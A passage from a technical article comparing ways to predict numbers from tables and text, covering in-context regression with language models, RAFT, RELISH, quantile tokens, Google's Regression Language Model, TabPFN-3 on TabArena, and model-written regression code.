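The two-column tasks hint that this matters. The model's answers closely matched those of sensible distance-based methods when the prompt placed each label next to its point. In a second experiment, the labels were in a separate file, and the model's predictions failed to fit the data in 10 of the 20 tasks, even though it had 160 examples instead of 60. That experiment also asked for an explanation and a formula, so the separate file may not be the cause. The copying test couldn't have detected the problem because each new row contained its own answer.

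The simplest next experiment would be to repeat the projections with each label at the end of its row. If the scores still fell, the number of columns or the length of the prompt would be the likely cause. The same procedure could use numeric targets, scored by R² instead of accuracy.

So far, there is good evidence that language models can predict numbers from ordinary tables with up to ten columns, and some evidence for up to 30. Anyone with a wider table could keep only the columns most likely to matter. Nafar and colleagues recommend this for tasks unfamiliar to the model, because it also leaves room for more examples.

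### The cost of a large table

A table with many rows is a problem even if it has few columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate the cost for 100,000 rows and 20 columns. At about 8 tokens per value, the calculation is

100,000 × 20 × 8 = 16 million tokens

This is far more than the limit of about a million tokens for the Claude models they considered. Even without that limit, reading the table once would cost about $80 at $5 per million tokens. Testing the method with their usual 25 splits of the data would cost about $2,000. Their own experiments, all on small tables, used $941 worth of input tokens.

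Eight tokens per value is realistic for long decimals but high for rounded numbers. A value of up to three digits and its comma take about two tokens with a tokeniser like GPT-4o's, so rounding would reduce the total to 4 million tokens and the cost to $20. Rounding didn't hurt accuracy in their tests, but even the rounded table would be too long.

A user could include only some of the rows, chosen at random or by their similarity to the new case. Geerts and colleagues used similarity to choose house sales. A method such as LightGBM can learn from all the rows.

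## Models trained or built to predict numbers

In-context regression uses a language model without changing it. The model can learn only from the rows that fit in the prompt, and its original training did not reward answers for being close to the correct number. To address these limits, researchers have trained language models on numeric targets, attached numeric outputs to them, and built separate networks for tables. A user can also have the language model write a program that does the regression.

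### Training on text and numbers

OmniPred is a language model trained on pairs of text and numbers to predict the number from the text. It stores what it learns in its weights, so the prompt needs no examples. Training on many tasks at once lowered its error, so the tasks evidently had something in common.

Google researchers Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) then applied the approach to the company's computing clusters. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, they trained a "Regression Language Model" to predict how efficiently a cluster would run under Borg, the system that assigns Google's computing jobs to machines. They measured efficiency as the number of instructions the cluster carries out per second for each unit of computing resource. Google can already calculate this with a detailed simulation, but each result takes 1 to 18 hours.

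Each input is a text record of the cluster's name, the time, the scheduler's settings, the machines and the jobs. The record is hard to turn into a table with fixed columns because the number of jobs and machines varies. An average record has about 270,000 characters, nearly all of them in the job profiles, which come last. The model takes about 2,000 tokens as input, so only a small part of the profiles fits.

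Akhauri and colleagues trained a network with just 60 million weights, without using ordinary text. It writes a number as a sign, digits and a power of ten, so 72.5 becomes "+", "7", "2", "5" and "E-1", meaning 725 × 10⁻¹. They kept the usual token loss, even though it doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the target, because with squared error the clusters whose targets vary most would have dominated training.

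After training on about a million records, the model reached a rank correlation of 0.86 on the cluster with the most varied targets. Rank correlation measures how well the predictions order the cases, and 1 is perfect. The average across clusters was 0.9 and the best was 0.99. Fine-tuning the model on 512 records from a new cluster gave about the same accuracy there, while an untrained network given the same 512 records did worse.

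The researchers also report a mean squared error 100 times lower than methods limited to tabular features could achieve. They calculated the lowest possible error for such methods and didn't fit one for this comparison. For example, if two flats have the same area and age but cost 290 and 310, a method that sees only area and age has to predict the same price for both, so its mean squared error can't fall below 100. In the Borg comparison, the only tabular features were the scheduler's settings, so the result shows that the text contained a lot of information that the settings lacked. A random forest given a good numeric summary of the same text might also have had an error far below the calculated limit.

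### Training with a numeric loss

Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, keeps numbers as text but trains the model on numerical error. As Su and Lease explain, the method starts with a fixed list of candidate numbers, v, and multiplies each by the model's probability for it, p(v). The sum is the prediction, and the loss for a true value y is

loss = (y − sum of v × p(v))²

In an earlier example, the correct price was 200 and the model gave it a probability of one half. The token loss was 0.69 whether the other half went to 199 or to 900. With RAFT, the prediction is 199.5 in the first case, for a loss of 0.25, and 550 in the second, for a loss of 122,500.

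This loss depends only on the mean. A model that assigned a probability of one half to both 100 and 300 would have a loss of zero for a true price of 200. The training therefore gives no reason to trust the spread of the probabilities as a measure of uncertainty.

Su and Lease also point out that the model can give some probability to text that isn't on the list, which pulls the prediction towards zero. If the candidates 200, 300 and 400 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the prediction is 20 + 210 + 40 = 270, although the probabilities are centred on 300. The prediction also can't exceed the largest candidate.

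### Adding a numeric output

RELISH, the method Su and Lease propose, predicts numbers from a language model's internal vectors instead of writing them as text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small extra network that reads these vectors, one for each token of the input. The network works in three steps.

1. Start with a learned vector of 256 numbers and use attention to take a weighted sum over all the input tokens.
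2. Update the vector with the result, then repeat both operations twice.
3. Convert the final vector into one number with a linear formula.

A simpler output network first averages the vectors of all the tokens. In a long text, one mistranslated word hardly changes this average, whereas attention can give that word a large weight.

Su and Lease tested RELISH with four open models of 8 to 32 billion weights. The six datasets contained human ratings of how similar two sentences are, how accurate a translation is, and how good a piece of AI-written code is. The table gives averages over all models and datasets, with the error as a percentage of the rating scale. The last two columns compare the time per prediction with RELISH's on one similarity dataset and one translation dataset.

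| Method | Correlation with true ratings | Error | Time, similarity | Time, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 0.550 | 25.1% | 4.9× | 6.5× |
| Prompt with 128 examples | 0.523 | 22.2% | 15.0× | 24.9× |
| Mean of 16 sampled replies | 0.560 | 25.5% | 12.4× | 14.2× |
| Simple output network | 0.563 | 17.8% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% | 5.3× | 13.1× |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6% | 1× | 1× |

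RELISH's error was a little over half that of the prompt with 128 examples, and it was 15 to 25 times faster. The simple network had about as many trained weights as RELISH, so much of RELISH's advantage must come from how it reads the tokens. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the error but lowered the correlation. The examples may have taught the models which part of the scale to use without helping them rank the texts.

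The comparison favours RELISH in several ways. It was trained on 5,700 to 7,000 examples for five of the datasets and 321 for the sixth, while the prompts held at most 128. Each prompted answer was a single random sample at a temperature of 0.7, which adds noise that greedy decoding would avoid. The models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

When Su and Lease reduced the training data, they compared RELISH with RAFT and the simple network. RAFT gave the best correlations with 64 to 256 examples. RELISH overtook it at 512 on the similarity dataset and at 1,024 on the translation dataset. On the full datasets, RAFT took 18 to 49 times as long to train as RELISH. The tests with reduced data did not include prompting, so they don't show whether someone with 128 rated texts should train a model or put the texts in a prompt.

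All the inputs were text, so the results may not carry over to tables of numbers. Still, there is some reason for optimism, because Lyu and colleagues could use a simple linear model to predict the energy content of foods from Qwen3-14B's internal vectors.

### Predicting a distribution with quantile tokens

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, extend this approach from predicting one number to predicting a whole distribution. They add 99 special tokens to the end of the input, one for each percentile from the 1st to the 99th. Each token can attend to different parts of the text, and a linear formula turns its final vector into the predicted value for that percentile. The standard alternative computes all 99 values from a single vector.

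They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on two tasks: predicting the range of an Airbnb listing's prices over several months, and how long a question on the programming site Stack Overflow took to get its answers. Some versions also received eight similar cases from the training data, with their known distributions. The table gives the average percentage error of the predicted quantiles for the model with 4 billion weights.

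| Method | Airbnb prices | Answer times |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output, no similar cases | 30.3% | 266.7% |
| Standard output, eight similar cases | 27.8% | 98.6% |
| Quantile tokens, eight similar cases | 26.9% | 84.3% |

The similar cases, which are in-context examples, reduced the error more than the quantile tokens did. They helped even though the model had already been trained on 768,000 Airbnb listings.

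Quantile tokens also narrowed the 90% intervals for Airbnb prices from 11.8% to 5.1% of the listing's median price. Intervals this narrow probably miss the true prices often, since the average error was 27%, though Zhu and colleagues count the narrowing as an improvement. A score that accounts for both accuracy and interval width was the same for the two methods (0.470).

The intervals are narrow partly because the model is trained to predict how much one listing's price varies from month to month, which differs from the uncertainty in its price estimate. With another loss function, the 95% intervals widened from about 4% to about 150% of the median price, and the score rose from 0.468 to 0.533. Zhu and colleagues consider such wide intervals impractical and note that this loss function directly targets the score. However, the narrow intervals would mislead a buyer who wants to know how wrong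 an estimate could be.

### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

TabPFN does not use language. Its developer, Prior Labs, trains it on artificial tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

1. Choose the number of rows and columns at random.
2. Draw a random diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, without loops.
3. Fill in random values for the variables that have no causes, then use random functions to calculate the others.
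4. Pick some of the variables as features and one as the target.

TabPFN is trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. In each one, it is given some rows with their targets and predicts the targets of the rest. It receives only unnamed columns of numbers, but the columns can be related to each other. For example, one variable might influence two others, much as distance from the city centre influences both the size and the price of a flat. Through this training, TabPFN learns a general way of predicting a target from examples, and its weights stay fixed when it receives a real table.

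This training makes the network's predictions approximately Bayesian. The best guess for a hidden target is an average of the predictions from every process that could have generated the visible rows, with more weight on the more likely processes. The invented tables therefore act as the prior. They also rule out contamination, because the network never trains on real data.

TabPFN-3 compresses each table row into one vector before it compares rows, whereas a row describing a flat, with names and units, takes about 25 tokens in a language model's prompt. For regression, TabPFN-3 divides the target's range into 5,000 intervals and gives each a probability, so a single pass produces a full predictive distribution. By default, it averages eight predictions from differently arranged and scaled versions of the table, which should reduce its slight sensitivity to column order.

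### TabPFN-3 on the TabArena benchmark

TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 real datasets, 13 of them for regression. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, on average.

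| Method | Elo on regression (95% interval) | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3-Plus (Thinking) | 1,959 (1,809–2,170) | 0.9% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,827 (1,685–2,082) | 1.6% |
| AutoGluon 1.5, four hours | 1,804 (1,707–1,937) | 3.2% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,513 (1,440–1,626) | 7.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,509 (1,419–1,616) | 7.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,424 (1,372–1,496) | 8.2% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,190 (1,112–1,289) | 11.3% |

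The "Thinking" version spends extra computation on each table. AutoGluon combines many models, including an older TabPFN, and CatBoost is another gradient boosting method.

TabPFN-3's lead of 23 points over AutoGluon corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. The intervals overlap almost completely, so 13 datasets are too few to separate the two. TabPFN-3 clearly leads tuned CatBoost, winning about 86% of comparisons, but the difference in error is modest. Even the best method on each dataset beat CatBoost by only 7.3% on average. Tuning and training CatBoost took about an hour per 1,000 rows, while preparing TabPFN-3 took less than two seconds.

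These figures come from the developer and date from May 2026. The ranking contains no general-purpose language models, so it can't show how TabPFN-3 compares with in-context regression by those models.

### Letting the language model write code

A language model that can run programs can do the calculation with statistical software. A few lines of Python are enough for the five flats.

```
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression

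flats = [[50, 30], [80, 10], [65, 20], [100, 5], [40, 45]]
prices = [210, 350, 280, 435, 155]
model = LinearRegression().fit(flats, prices)
print(model.predict([[70, 15]]))
```

The program prints 305, the correct price. If the language model chooses a suitable method and makes no programming mistakes, its predictions are exactly as good as that method's, so the baselines in earlier sections indicate roughly how accurate to expect them to be. On Liu and colleagues' ten-feature data, for example, a program that called linear regression would have been far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini was with 500 examples in its prompt. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better on machine-learning tasks when they could execute code, which suggests that recent models can choose and run such methods well.

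Standard software ignores the column names, which is a disadvantage when there are only a few rows. A language model can use what it has learned about the subject when it writes the program. In the beam problem, the examples couldn't show whether width or depth mattered more, but a model that has learned the physics could write the correct formula, C / (width × depth³), into the program and use the data only to find C. One beam with sides of 100 and a deflection of 1.6 gives C = 1.6 × 100 × 100³ = 1.6 × 10⁸. The program then does the arithmetic exactly, and an engineer can check the formula before relying on it.

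### Choosing a method

The number of rows matters most. The evidence for in-context regression is strongest with five or ten rows and informative column names. At around a hundred rows, the strongest language models and TabPFN are about equally accurate, and putting a table with thousands of rows in a prompt makes little sense. If the columns have names like "X0", language models have no clear advantage even with five rows, and TabPFN did better from 25 rows on.

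A tabular method is the safer choice for wide tables. The evidence for in-context regression covers up to ten columns well and up to 30 less well. Prior Labs reports strong results for TabPFN-3 with a million rows and 200 columns or 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabPFN-3 also did well at classification with a few hundred rows and up to about 22,000 columns.

Most tabular methods can't process free text, so data that includes it may need a different method. Prompting is the easiest option with a handful of rated texts, and RAFT or RELISH becomes attractive with hundreds or thousands. Both need access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial chatbots. For tables with some text columns, Prior Labs sells a version of TabPFN-3 that accepts text directly. A Regression Language Model suits an organisation with a large archive of technical records with known outcomes, such as Google.

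Computing time per prediction matters mainly when there are many predictions to make, such as for a million flats. In Su and Lease's similarity test, 1,000 predictions took about 16 minutes with 128 examples in the prompt and 65 seconds with RELISH, both on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. TabPFN-3 took about half a second per 1,000 rows on a single processor in the TabArena regression tests, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The licence for the free version of TabPFN-3 excludes commercial use.

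A bank that has to justify a valuation may need the same input to give the same output every time. Commercial language models can't guarantee this even with greedy decoding, and their providers can change or withdraw them. The output of a saved program is much easier to reproduce if the data, software versions and random seed are fixed. If a language model wrote the program, the bank should rerun the saved program instead of requesting a new one, which could contain different code and give a different price.
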